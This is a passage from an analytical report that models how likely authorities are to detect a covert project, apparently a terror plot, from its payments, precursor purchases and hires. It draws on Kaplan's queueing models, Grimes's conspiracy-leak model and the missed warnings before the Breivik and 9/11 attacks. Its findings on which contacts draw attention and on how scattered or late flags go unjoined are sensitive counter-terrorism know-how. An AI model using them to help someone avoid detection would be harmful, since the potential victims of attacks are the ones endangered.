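The lower limit of *a* for payments assumes that the project's payments look like everyone else's. Americans make roughly 200 billion non-cash payments a year, by the Federal Reserve's count. Dividing 4.8 million reports by that number gives about one report for every 40,000 payments, or 0.00002. This is only a rough estimate for an ordinary payment. The true chance could be higher because one report often covers several payments, or lower because reports are concentrated on payments that look odd.

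Data on people whom the FBI considers potentially dangerous give an upper limit. In the 2025 financial year, 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. If each investigation concerned one person who had made only 100 payments, the average chance that a payment led to the first report would be about 0.0015. Most people make more payments than that, so the real figure is probably lower. The 15.1% also includes cash reports, which require no suspicion, and may include reports that banks filed only after the FBI asked about a customer. An *a* above 0.002 for a typical payment would therefore need special evidence, such as evidence that the payment went to someone already on a watch list.

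For payments, *f* ranges from 1% to 10%. The upper end comes from Europol and Baer, and the banks' median of 4% lies in the middle. The lower end allows for kinds of report that investigators almost never pursue. The figures from Europol, Baer and the banks are all at least eight years old. They describe the average report, so an unusually alarming one could have a higher *f*.

For a listed good, the guess for *a* ranges from 0.02 to 0.3. It goes as low as 0.02 because some sellers barely knew their duty and many attackers bought precursors without being stopped. It goes as high as 0.3 because trained staff do report strange customers, and some of those reports have helped prevent attacks. The guess for *f* is high because of the arithmetic of small groups and because most of these reports go to the police. No published figure confirms either range.

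Staff at other sellers and carriers see the goods or the parcel, so their *a* could be somewhat higher than a bank's, and a worker's could be higher still. The higher *f* for hires is based on the British figures for reports from private individuals, which are weak evidence at best. The range for a hire covers the whole job, so the lower part is more suitable for a job of a few days.

These figures give an average *a* between about 0.0001 and 0.006 for the 97 contacts in the example project that are not purchases of listed goods. For each of the three purchases of listed goods, even the lowest values in the table give an *a* × *f* of 0.006, 30 times the highest value for a payment. This contrast depends on two guesses, so an official who could commission only one new measurement should probably choose trial purchases of listed goods.

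## Combining many contacts into one probability

The chance *q* describes a single contact. An official judging a whole project needs the chance that at least one contact leads to detection in time. The easiest way to calculate this is to find the chance that no contact does, and subtract it from one.

### From one contact to a hundred

If a contact gets the project found in time with chance *q*, it fails to do so with chance 1 − *q*. Two contacts both fail with chance (1 − *q*) × (1 − *q*), and *n* contacts all fail with chance (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of detection in time is therefore:

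*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The same reasoning gives the chance of throwing at least one six with a die. For four throws, it is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. Adding 1/6 four times would give 67%, which is too high because it counts a run with two sixes twice.

Suppose a project has 100 contacts, each with an *a* of 5%, an *f* of 4% and an *s* of 50%. Multiplying the three gives a *q* of 0.1% for each contact. The 4% is the median from the old survey of American banks. The 5% is too high for most contacts, judging by the ranges in the last section, but the total is still low.

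| Event | Chance for one contact | Chance of at least one in 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone flags the contact | 5% | 99.4% |
| An authority follows up | 0.2% | 18.1% |
| Detection in time | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Both sides of the dispute can be right about this project. It draws five flags on average and almost certainly draws at least one, as people who expect the traces to attract attention would predict. It also has a 90% chance of finishing undetected, as the sceptics would predict. More than 99% of projects that finish undetected will have drawn at least one flag, so investigators who find one in hindsight can infer very little from it about how likely detection had been.

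The risk grows with every contact, but slowly at this value of *q*. The project would need 693 contacts for an even chance of detection and nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance. For small values of *q*, the probability of detection is approximately 1 − e^(−*nq*), where e is about 2.718. This depends only on the product *nq*. It is about 10% when *nq* is 0.1, 63% when *nq* is 1 and 95% when *nq* is 3. Tenfold uncertainty about *q* therefore affects the estimate as much as not knowing whether the project has 100 contacts or 1,000.

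Real contacts differ from one another, so it is better to give each its own *q* and multiply the separate chances of failure:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

Suppose *s* is 50% for every contact in the example project from the earlier sections. The chance of detection in time is then 0.9% if every *a* and *f* is at the bottom of its range, and 39% if every one is at the top. These are outer limits, since the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high.

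Nearly all of this probability comes from the three purchases of listed goods. The other 97 contacts together give a total between 0.008% and 5%. An official who learns that a project needs no listed goods should therefore greatly lower the estimate, even though the number of contacts has hardly changed.

### When contacts fail together

Multiplying the chances of failure is correct only if the contacts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others. Independence is doubtful because many contacts depend on the same people and institutions. If the unit that reads sellers' reports has too few staff, it will neglect all the reports about a project. If shops and banks train their employees to look for a different sort of plot, all of those employees may fail to recognise this one.

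An extreme example shows how much this matters. Suppose *q* is 2% in half of all possible worlds and zero in the other half, and nobody knows which kind of world this is. The average *q* is 1%, and putting 1% into the formula for 100 contacts gives 63%. But the correct method is to work out the total for each kind of world and then take the average:

- Where *q* is 2%, the total is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.
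- Where *q* is zero, the total is zero.
- The average is 43%.

The 63% figure is too high because it treats the chance of detection as evenly spread, when it is concentrated in scenarios where several contacts could each expose the project. Any exposure after the first adds nothing to the probability of being noticed. In this example, that probability cannot exceed 50%, however many contacts the project makes.

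A project's survival is also evidence about whether it is in a world with working detection. After 50 contacts without detection, the chance that it is in such a world has fallen from 50% to 27%, and the average *q* for its next contact has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%. A long run of undetected contacts is therefore a reason to lower the estimated risk of the next one.

Variation in *q* within a single project matters much less. If 50 of its contacts have a *q* of 2% and the other 50 have a *q* of zero, the average is again 1%, but the total is 64%, almost the same as for 100 equal contacts. Uncertainty about something that affects all the contacts at once is what lowers the total.

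The wide ranges for *a* and *f* are partly uncertainty of this kind. Suppose an analyst thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and that whichever value is correct applies to the whole project. The total probabilities for 100 contacts are 1%, 9.5% and 63%, which average 25%. Averaging the three values of *q* first and using the formula once would give 31%.

Dependence between contacts can also raise the total probability, for instance if a flag about one purchase makes an official examine the next more closely. The formula omits this effect because *q* describes contacts acting alone.

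### Old records and the length of a project

So far, each contact has had one chance to expose the project, at about the time it happened. But a seller's invoice still exists a year later, and someone may look at it again. To include these later chances, an analyst can use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that someone now detects a project nobody has detected before. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole life of the project gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of detection is:

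*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

This is the earlier approximation with *H* in place of *nq*.

Suppose a project makes ten contacts a month and all the records stay searchable. Each month, every record on file has a 0.1% chance of a review that exposes the project in time. After *t* months there are 10*t* records, so the hazard rate is 0.01*t* a month. It starts at zero and rises steadily, which means that its average over *T* months is half its final value, or 0.005*T*. Multiplying this average by the length of the project gives:

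*H* = 0.005*T*²

The cumulative hazard *H* is 0.72 after one year and 2.88 after two, so the chance of detection rises from 51% to 94%. Doubling the project's length quadruples *H* because it doubles both the number of records and the time in which someone can find them.

These totals are much higher than the 9.5% in the running example, mainly because the assumed review rate is high. In the one-year project, an average record spends six months on file and has about a 0.6% chance of exposing the project, six times the *q* of the running example. The true review rate may be close to zero for a project that nobody suspects, since investigators typically search for a name they already have. Reviews may also depend on one another, as contacts do.

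The square law holds only while the records exist. If everyone deleted them after six months, the number on file would stop growing at 60, and the chance of detection over two years would fall from 94% to 72%. That drop is one way to measure the value of rules on how long firms must keep records.

Time also determines *s*. If a project spreads its contacts evenly over its length *T*, and the authorities need a time *d* to get from a contact to the project behind it, only contacts made at least *d* before the end can lead them to it in time, so *s* is 1 − *d*/*T*. The 50% in the running example would apply if discovery took six months and the project lasted a year.

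### The race between detection and completion

*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, instead of counting contacts. In the model, terrorist plots are the customers and undercover agents are the servers. A plot that ends in an attack is a customer who leaves before being served. Unlike ordinary customers, plots hide, so some agents can be free while plots are still waiting.

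In Kaplan's main example, plotters start 100 plots a year and need an average of one year to complete each. There are 30 agents. Each free agent finds any particular plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, and then spends three months on average with that plot until the arrests. In the long run, about 15 agents are busy and 15 are free. The free agents therefore find each plot at a rate of 1.5 a year, while plots reach completion at a rate of one a year. The share that the agents stop is:

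detection rate ÷ (detection rate + completion rate) = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

The number of undetected plots under way at any moment falls from 100 to 40. If work on known plots took no time, all 30 agents would be free to search, and the share would be 75%.

The formula implies diminishing returns. When agents stop 80% of plots, the detection rate is four times the completion rate. Doubling the detection rate raises the share of plots stopped only to 89%. An account by IIASA, an international research institute where Kaplan spoke in 2013, gives the same figures for doubling the number of FBI agents, and adds that no number of agents can bring the share to 100%. Extra effort achieves more where detection is weak. If agents stop 10% of plots, doubling the detection rate nearly doubles that share, to 18%.

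False leads keep agents busy, which reduces the share of plots they stop. Kaplan's example is suicide bombings in Israel, where official figures for 2000 to 2007 suggested that the authorities stopped 66 a year and failed to stop 19, a share of 78%. The number of agents was secret, so Kaplan assumed 50 teams, and also assumed that only one in ten of the plots they pursued was real. On those assumptions, about 37 teams are following false leads at any time, four are following real plots and nine are free to search. Kaplan's equations imply that the same teams would stop about 95% of plots if they never followed a false lead, but that figure also depends on the assumptions.

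For a physical project, the model's main weakness is that the detection rate doesn't depend on what the plotters do, so a plot that makes 100 purchases is no easier to find than one that makes none. Kaplan also assumed that agents always stop a plot once they have found it, which amounts to setting *s* to 100%. The model is most useful for showing that halving the completion rate has the same effect on the share as doubling the detection rate.

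The simple formula doesn't require constant rates. *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots*, an MIT seminar (Kaplan, 2013), showed that related formulas for the number of agents hold if the chance of detection at each moment is proportional to the chance of an attack at that moment. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) used the same assumption to compare the cost of agents with the benefit of preventing attacks. The assumption is plausible if plotters become easier to notice as they get closer to acting. It is less plausible for a project that can't finish until its last delivery arrives, because the chance of completion is zero for months while people could already notice the purchases.

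The share of projects detected in time depends on how completion times vary as well as on their average. Suppose the detection rate is 1.5 a year and projects would take an average of one year. If their chance of completion is the same at every moment, the agents stop 60%, as in Kaplan's example. If every project takes exactly one year, they stop 78%. The first figure is lower because many projects finish within a few months, before anyone has had much chance to find them.

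### How long plots last

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan 2012) uses court documents and other public sources to identify 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Approximate start dates could be established for 30 of them.

Court documents rarely give the exact day someone decided to commit an attack, so Kaplan recorded the earliest and latest plausible start dates. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, for example, members trained together on 3 January 2006, and one scouted the base on 11 August. The arrests came on 7 May 2007, so the plot lasted between 269 and 489 days. Kaplan treated every start date in each range as equally likely, and corrected for plots the study could have missed because they ended outside its ten-year period.

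The estimated mean duration was 270 days, with a standard error of about 40 days, and 95% of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days. A model with two stages fitted the data significantly better than one in which a plot was equally likely to end at any moment. Kaplan interprets the first stage as choosing a target and a method, and the second as making the arrangements and carrying out the plan. With two stages, very short plots are less common. In the example with a detection rate of 1.5 a year and an average completion time of one year, two equal stages would raise the share stopped from 60% to 67%.

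Kaplan also used the mean to estimate how many plots were under way at once. Under Little's law, this number equals the rate at which plots begin multiplied by their average length. About three plots began each year and lasted about three quarters of a year on average, which gives an average of 2.3 in progress, or 2.6 after allowing for the five plots without usable starting dates.

Kaplan measured each plot until an arrest or an attack, whichever came first, so these durations don't show how long plotters need to finish. Of the 35 plots, 28 ended in arrests, and many of those would have lasted longer if nobody had intervened. In some cases, investigators decided when to end the plot. The IIASA account describes undercover FBI agents who led a would-be bomber along for months in 2012 and supplied a fake bomb before the arrest. Kaplan's figures also leave out abandoned plots, which could have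 been shorter or longer.

Even so, the range helps test how much an estimate depends on a project's length. With ten contacts a month and the review rate from the stored-records example, the chance of detection is 0.6% for a 33-day project, 33% for a 270-day project and 95% for a 750-day project. An official who doesn't know whether a project would take one month or two years therefore can't estimate its risk well, even with a perfect estimate for each record.

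A project's length has a similar effect on *s*. If a bank took the full 30 days to report a payment and Europol then waited its average of 50 days for account information, 80 days would pass before anyone investigated. With contacts spread evenly, *s* could then be at most 70% in a 270-day project and would be zero in a 33-day one.

### Secrets that depend on many people

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated how long a large group could keep a secret before an insider leaked it, to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model has the same structure as the formula for contacts, but with people instead of purchases.

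Let *p* be the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. As Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains in deriving the formula, *N* people all keep the secret for a year with chance (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes used this as a constant hazard rate, φ, which makes the chance of exposure within *t* years:

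*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

To estimate *p*, Grimes worked backwards from three scandals that had become public:

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

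Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, a 50% chance over six years means a hazard rate of about 11.6% a year. Divided among 30,000 people, that is roughly four in a million per person each year. Grimes used this figure, the lowest of the three, to favor the supposed conspirators. With 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, the chance of exposure would pass 95% in less than four years. To keep the chance below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have no more than 1,257 members.

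Readers soon found a mistake in the equations. Grimes had also considered groups that shrink as their members die, and for these the published chance of exposure rose for some years and then fell. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this was impossible. The chance that a secret has come out by a given date can't be lower for a later date. Grimes had treated the number of people still alive on that date as if it had been the number all along.

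In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) accepted the point and replaced the formula with one that adds up the hazard rate over time, as in the example of stored records. In the paper's example of 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, the faulty curve peaked at 12% and then declined. The corrected curve keeps rising until it levels off at about 30%. The main results didn't change, because they assumed groups of constant size.

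The estimate of *p* is a more serious problem. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that Grimes had only three examples, had guessed how many people were involved and had no data on secrets that never came out. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the economist Richard Tol wrote that there were too few observations to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled Grimes's paper, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

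Using only exposed secrets makes *p* too high. If, for every programme like PRISM that was exposed within six years, nine others of the same size stayed secret for those six years, there would be one exposure in 60 programme-years. That is a hazard rate of 1.7% a year, about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Counting too many people has the opposite effect. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate were the agency's entire staff, and if only 300 of them knew enough to expose the programme, *p* would be 100 times higher. Grimes conceded that the choice of cases might bias the estimate upwards, but thought the generous headcounts more than offset this. Nobody can check that without knowing how many secrets survive.

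*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) challenged the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Several people had revealed parts of the National Security Agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but little happened until he provided proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group of African-American professionals sent an editorial denouncing the study to two national newspapers, without result. This is the most useful of the criticisms for estimating the risk to a physical project, because a leak is only a flag that someone still has to follow up. Grimes treated the leak and the follow-up as one event, which left out the step at which most warnings seem to fail.

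*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), a later article, used the corrected formula and varied *p* by a factor of 100. Grimes also replied to the objection that only a few people in an organisation need to know the truth. In science, he argued, outside researchers check one another's claims, so they would have to join the deception too. That argument is reasonable for a medical hoax, but it doesn't apply to a private project whose results nobody is trying to reproduce.

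The later article also reveals that the model's results for large groups depend on the unit of time. Because φ is a probability, it can never exceed one per unit. The 2016 version counts in years, so even an unlimited number of people would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and 714,000 people take 3.17 years. In the 2021 version, which counts in weeks, about 887,000 people take 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from changing the unit. The problem disappears for small groups, where φ is far below one in either unit.

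The model is least useful to an official assessing a project when the group is small. As Ross notes, the argument can't rule out a small conspiracy that has no need to recruit more members. For the five workers in the example project, Grimes's lowest leak rate gives about a one in 50,000 chance of exposure over a year, and the highest gives about one in 800. The ranges for hires in the last section, with *s* at 50%, give between one in 20,000 and one in 25. Grimes's rates describe people who know a secret and are mostly committed to keeping it. A hired worker may know much less about the plan, but has little reason to protect it.

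## Asking whether separate warnings would be joined in time

The formula for many contacts leaves out whether anyone would join the separate warnings, and the sceptics mainly argue that this rarely happens in time. If they are right, more contacts add little risk of detection, because the new traces end up with still more people who don't talk to one another.

### What scattering costs

In the running example, a project makes 100 contacts, which draw five flags on average. Suppose no authority acts on a single flag, a sensible policy if most single flags are false. The flags go to desks (the people or teams who read them), and a desk always acts once it has two flags about the same project.

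If flags are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events. A desk that expects *m* flags receives none with chance e^(−*m*) and exactly one with chance *m* × e^(−*m*). The chance that it receives at least two is therefore:

1 − (1 + *m*) × e^(−*m*)

If all the flags go to one desk, *m* is 5 and the chance of action is 96%. If the same flags are spread evenly over 20 desks, *m* is 0.25 at each, and any one desk has a 2.6% chance of receiving two or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 acts is then 1 − 0.974²⁰, or about 42%.

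| Flags a desk needs before it acts | One desk | 20 desks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 99% |
| Two | 96% | 42% |
| Three | 88% | 4% |

Scattering does no harm when one flag is enough, and it does more harm the more flags a desk needs.

Assuming twenty desks may be too pessimistic. In most countries, all the banks report to one financial intelligence unit, and sellers of explosives precursors report to one police office. With four desks, the chance under the two-flag rule is 83%. But someone at the desk also has to notice that two flags concern the same project, which is hard at an office like FinCEN that receives 4.8 million reports a year. If two analysts read the reports weeks apart, they may be no more likely to connect them than if the reports had gone to different agencies.

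### A list of 41 names

The calculation assumes that a desk that receives two flags always acts on them. In Norway, one desk received two related warnings within three days and did very little with them. On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and a gun at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. His name had been in the files of the Police Security Service, PST, for more than seven months. PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012) evaluates what went wrong.

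The warning came from Global Shield, an international customs project that monitored trade in explosives precursors. In late 2010 an official at Norway's customs directorate noticed that a private individual had imported one of the monitored substances from a foreign firm. The official looked the firm up in the national register of currency payments and found that 41 people in Norway had made 63 payments to it that year. On 3 December the official e-mailed PST about the importer and attached the list of 41. Breivik was on the list because he had paid the firm 122 kroner.

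The official had already combined a customs record with payment records, but this depended on one person's initiative. Global Shield was mainly about exports, but Norwegian customs had chosen to look at individual imports as well, according to the finance minister's answers to a parliamentary committee (Finansdepartementet, *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortinget, Den særskilte komite*, 2011).

A PST officer searched the service's intelligence register for the importer that same day and found nothing. Nobody at PST checked the 41 names until after the attacks. PST archived the e-mail on 10 March 2011 and closed the matter on 5 May, using a code for cases closed without action.

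The 22 July Commission (22. juli-kommisjonen, 2012), the independent commission on the attacks, describes a second e-mail that the evaluation leaves out. A postal employee had told customs about a growing number of parcels from abroad that might contain material for explosives. The customs official consulted the civil-protection directorate, which confirmed that such substances could be misused and recommended telling the police. On 6 December the official forwarded the exchange to PST. The directorate also raised the matter in a letter to the Ministry of Justice about its budget, but the ministry treated it only as a budget question and didn't inform PST.

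The two accounts differ on how the matter ended. According to 22. juli-kommisjonen, PST's managers finally gave the case to an officer on 28 April 2011. He replied that he would be away for ten weeks and would start work on it over the summer. The documents were still waiting for him on the day of the attacks. In both accounts, nobody had examined the list.

### Whether a check would have exposed Breivik

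For its evaluation, PST reconstructed what an officer would have found by looking up all 41 people in December 2010. Only one of them, someone other than Breivik, was in PST's own register, and about half were in ordinary police registers. Nine people stood out, three because of a recorded connection with explosives and the others because they owned many guns or had a record of violence, threats or other crime. Breivik was not one of the nine. He had an old fine for graffiti, a conviction for drunk driving on a moped, a dropped financial case and licences for two guns.

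His payments looked ordinary too. The currency register held 100 transactions in his name, while the average for everyone on the list was just over 70. A larger payment later that December would have shown up, but only the authorities in the seller's country could have found out what it was for.

PST also considered what would have happened if officers had visited everyone on the list. The visits would have been voluntary, and officers would have had no grounds for a search. Breivik was still living with his mother in Oslo and would not move to the farm where he built the bomb until months later. PST thought talking to him then would probably have revealed nothing useful. It concluded that neither handling the list normally nor giving it much higher priority would realistically have exposed him.

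PST had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and 22. juli-kommisjonen was more critical. It thought PST had assumed its usual way of working, in which odd purchases alone were no reason to investigate. A more active officer could also have compared the 41 names with customs and postal records, and would have found other purchases by Breivik that looked worrying together with his gun licences. Several of the risk indicators that Global Shield had sent to its members also applied to him. But such a check would have required persistence and a high priority, and might have conflicted with the secrecy rules for customs data.

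The 22 July Commission's *Preliminary English Version of Selected Chapters* (2012) concludes that PST could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks with better methods and a broader focus. But the commission had no grounds for saying that PST "could and should have averted the attacks".

*Attacks could have been prevented* (newsinenglish.no, 2011) said that a confidential American customs report on Global Shield suggested that better coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks. The finance minister, who had the report, told parliament that it made no such claim. The summary quoted by Finansdepartementet said only that the bombing demonstrated the need for a coordinated effort like Global Shield and that "no country is immune from terrorist acts", so the American report adds nothing to the evidence about Breivik.

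The evaluation and the commission both accept that PST handled the warning badly, which concerns *f*, the chance of follow-up. They differ on how much a determined officer would have learned, but neither claims that follow-up would have stopped the attacks. PST's reconstruction is detailed enough to suggest that an officer was unlikely to succeed quickly. It is weaker evidence about a long inquiry, because PST didn't test the broader search that the commission had in mind.

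Breivik's case supports the sceptics' conclusion but weakens their premise that the traces would look suspicious if somebody combined them. Customs did combine some of the traces, and Breivik still looked more ordinary than many of the others. Combining records can fail either because nobody reads the result or because the result is still not alarming enough.

An early check of the customs list might still have found somebody dangerous, even if it had missed Breivik. After the attacks, PST decided to contact 139 people who had dealt with firms that Breivik had used or approached, including 29 from the list. PST paid particular attention to two of them, both from the list, because it suspected them of buying chemicals that could be used to make explosives. The police arrested one of the two.

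### Why nobody checked the names

The most direct cause was that PST had told customs in November 2010 where to send information but hadn't decided who would deal with it. The counter-extremism section received the e-mails. According to 22. juli-kommisjonen, a liaison officer passed them to the non-proliferation section, which replied that it dealt with exports rather than imports. One officer in the counter-terrorism section, who spent about a third of his time on weapons and chemicals, had been interested since February but needed permission from his superior, who was waiting for a decision from his own superior. PST took 146 days to find someone to handle the matter.

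This doesn't seem to have been an isolated case. A senior manager told the commission that on days when he distributed incoming documents, one to four of them had no obvious owner. An official who wants to estimate *f* for an unusual kind of flag could start by asking which specific team would receive it.

The law was a second cause, although people at PST seem to have thought it stricter than it was. PST could keep unconfirmed information about a person for four months while it assessed whether the information was relevant. If an officer had entered Breivik's name on 3 December and learned nothing more, PST would have had to delete the entry in early April. An officer searching in May, when Breivik was preparing the bomb at the farm, would have found no sign that his name had come up before.

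PST thought it had no basis for a longer entry, because lawful payments to a lawful firm didn't support any hypothesis about a crime. The commission had little doubt that PST could have registered all 41 people and used the four months to look for more. PST's own staff survey partly supports the commission. Some officers thought the threshold for registering people was higher than it was, and many feared criticism for getting it wrong. Nobody checked whether PST had kept too little information, though outside inspectors did check for too much.

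The 22 July Commission found that Norwegian customs officials needed stronger suspicion to tell the Police Security Service (PST) about worrying items in a traveller's luggage than PST needed to use listening devices for prevention. A rule like this makes it harder to join separate warnings, because the official who notices something may not be allowed to pass it on.

The list also gave names and payments but not what anyone had bought, so the 41 could have been customers for harmless goods. The postal service's concerns in the second e-mail would have made the payments look more worrying. The liaison officer handed over both e-mails together, but PST didn't recognise the link between them, and the two-flag rule depends on someone doing so.

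Finally, PST gave priority to violent Islamist groups, as the Ministry of Justice wanted, and it looked for people with violent intentions before asking what they were buying. Other countries may have done no better. PST asked the security services it usually compares itself with, and only one had heard of Global Shield, though it hadn't taken part either.

### Missed links in the United States

American agencies missed more promising links before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had a valid US visa, but it didn't put him on a watch list or tell the FBI. He and another hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, went on a watch list only in late August 2001, less than three weeks before the attacks, according to Fox News' *Fast Facts Missed Opportunities*, a summary of the 9/11 Commission's findings. Officials had also failed to share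 information that connected Mihdhar with people involved in the bombing of the USS Cole in October 2000. *The 9/11 Commission Report (Late Leads)*, a chapter of the commission's report reposted by Fitzgerald, describes four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have renewed the search for the two men.

The FBI also had leads of its own. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011), a study of how American police use tips about terrorism, mentions two. In August 2001 the FBI didn't authorise a search of a computer belonging to Zacarias Moussaoui, who was later convicted of conspiring with the hijackers. It also failed to act on requests to investigate suspicious people who wanted flight training in Phoenix.

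These examples are only partly relevant to a physical project. An agency already suspected Mihdhar and Hazmi by name, so joining the warnings required little more than passing on two names. With an unknown project, there are purchases and payments but no name to pass on. Agencies failed at the easier task for 19 months, so there is little reason to expect them to connect those purchases and payments quickly.

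The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* cites Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who observed that a warning looks clear only after the disaster. The same caution applies to the Norwegian list, because nobody has counted how many similar lists PST received that contained no one dangerous.

After 2001, American states set up fusion centres, where police and other agencies share information with each other and the federal government. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a harsh review of them. Its investigators had read more than 600 unclassified reports from about a year of the centres' work and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. They described the reporting as "rarely timely". Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* mentions one report about a Muslim community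 group's reading list. Estimates of how much federal money the centres had cost ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

The Department of Homeland Security called the review outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored how local governments benefit from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the review and said that fusion centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union.

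Both sides could be right, because a centre can help an existing investigation without discovering a plot. The lack of discoveries is also weaker evidence against the centres than it seems. By Kaplan's count, only about three jihadi plots a year began in the United States in that decade, so even excellent centres would have had few to find. The review is better evidence about the quality of the reports. If many reports are late or unrelated to terrorism, analysts will find it harder to spot two that concern the same plot.

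Between April and November 2010, Strom and colleagues interviewed 20 people at a local police department, four fusion centres and intelligence organisations about how they handled suspicious activity reports. These reports came from police officers and members of the public rather than banks. Every organisation used its own form, and many had free-text fields that were hard to search or compare. No organisation regularly used a rating scheme, so analysts judged each report mostly from experience.

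Most of the organisations also had analysts who took turns reading reports, so flags about one project can be split among several people in the same office. If five analysts each read a fifth of the flags in the running example, and none knows what the others have seen, the chance that one of them reads two flags about the project is 78%, compared with 96% for a single reader with a perfect memory.

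Staff tended to pass a report up the chain if there was any suspicion at all, which Strom and colleagues warned could fill federal databases with reports of little value. Local staff rarely learned what happened to the reports they passed on, so they couldn't learn which ones were useful. The lack of feedback could also discourage them from reporting. One interviewee thought the challenge was to make use of existing information rather than gather more.

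The interviews covered only twenty people and are now 16 years old. A national programme to standardise these reports was already under way, so some of the problems may have become less serious since. The interviews are most useful as a source of questions to ask about a particular system, such as whether it uses a common form and whether anyone compares new reports with old ones.

### How much time is left

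Fusion also affects *s*, the chance that follow-up comes soon enough, because a case that needs two flags can't begin until the second one arrives. In the running example, the project lasts a year and the authorities need six months to get from a flag to the project, so a single desk must have two flags by the end of the sixth month. By then it will have received 2.5 on average, and the chance that it has at least two is 71%, compared with 96% over the whole year. With 20 desks, the chance is 13%, compared with 42% over the whole year.

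These figures assume that the desk starts work at once. If it first spends five months looking for someone to take the case, as PST did, both flags must arrive in the first month. A single desk's chance then drops to 7%, about half the figure for 20 scattered desks that act immediately. Shortening the wait at an existing desk might therefore improve detection more than sending it more flags.

The Norwegian delay would matter even more for a shorter project. Kaplan estimated that jihadi plots in the United States lasted 270 days on average. If finding an owner takes 146 days and the rest of the inquiry takes no time, *s* can be at most 46% for a 270-day project with evenly spread contacts. It is zero for a project shorter than 146 days.

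Breivik's case also suggests that a flag can come too early. In December 2010 there was little for a visitor to see. PST thought the chance of exposing him would have been higher after he moved to the farm, where he and his activities stood out in several ways. The formula for *s* in the last section doesn't account for this, because it assumes that any contact is useful if it happens long enough before the end.

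Suppose the authorities make a single visit three months after a contact, and a year-long project shows nothing suspicious in its first six months. A visit prompted by a contact in the first three months finds nothing, and one prompted by a contact in the last three months comes too late. Only contacts in the middle six months can expose the project, so *s* is 50%. If there were something to see from the start, *s* would be 75%. Keeping early contacts on file and looking again later would recover some of the difference, but a rule like PST's four-month limit can prevent that.

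### When one flag is enough

People who expect a long project to be noticed can reply that a second warning is necessary only when the first is weak. A worker who has seen what is happening at a site can tell the police where to go and why, and the police can act on that without bank records or any other warning.

Suppose each of the five expected flags has a 10% chance of being strong enough that any desk would act on it alone. The project then draws 0.5 strong flags on average, and the chance of at least one is 39%, whether the flags go to one desk or to 20. If only half of the strong flags arrive early enough, the chance of getting one in time is 22%, which is still higher than the 13% for 20 desks that each need two flags.

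Some evidence suggests that strong flags matter more in practice than links between separate warnings. Strom and colleagues examined 68 foiled American plots. In 31 of them, the first clue was enough to start a full investigation. Links to other investigations or databases were decisive in only three, although public sources probably understate such links.

Even the most hopeful scenario in PST's evaluation depends on a single report. If PST had earlier asked certain sellers to report customers who seemed odd, one of them might have reported a purchase that Breivik made in May 2011. The local PST office might then have visited the farm and discovered what he was doing. PST considered this chain of events too long to be realistic. But it would not have required anyone to compare 41 people or combine several registers, and the visit would have come when there was evidence on the farm.

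The strength of this reply depends on the project. In the example with 100 contacts, the three purchases of listed goods and the five hires are the most likely to raise strong flags. A project without such contacts would raise mostly weak flags, and the sceptics' objection would apply to nearly all of them.

An analyst can include both possibilities by treating fusion as a second route to detection. Let *P*₁ be the chance that some contact exposes the project by itself, and let *J* be the chance that joined traces or flags expose it in time if no single contact does. The total is:

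*P* = *P*₁ + (1 − *P*₁) × *J*

If *P*₁ is 9.5%, as in the running example, and *J* is assumed to be 5%, the total is 14%. None of the cases here gives a measured value for *J*. A low value is reasonable unless the analyst can name a team that would receive the separate warnings, recognise that they are connected, and have the authority and time to act on them.

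## Judging systems that pool records across sellers

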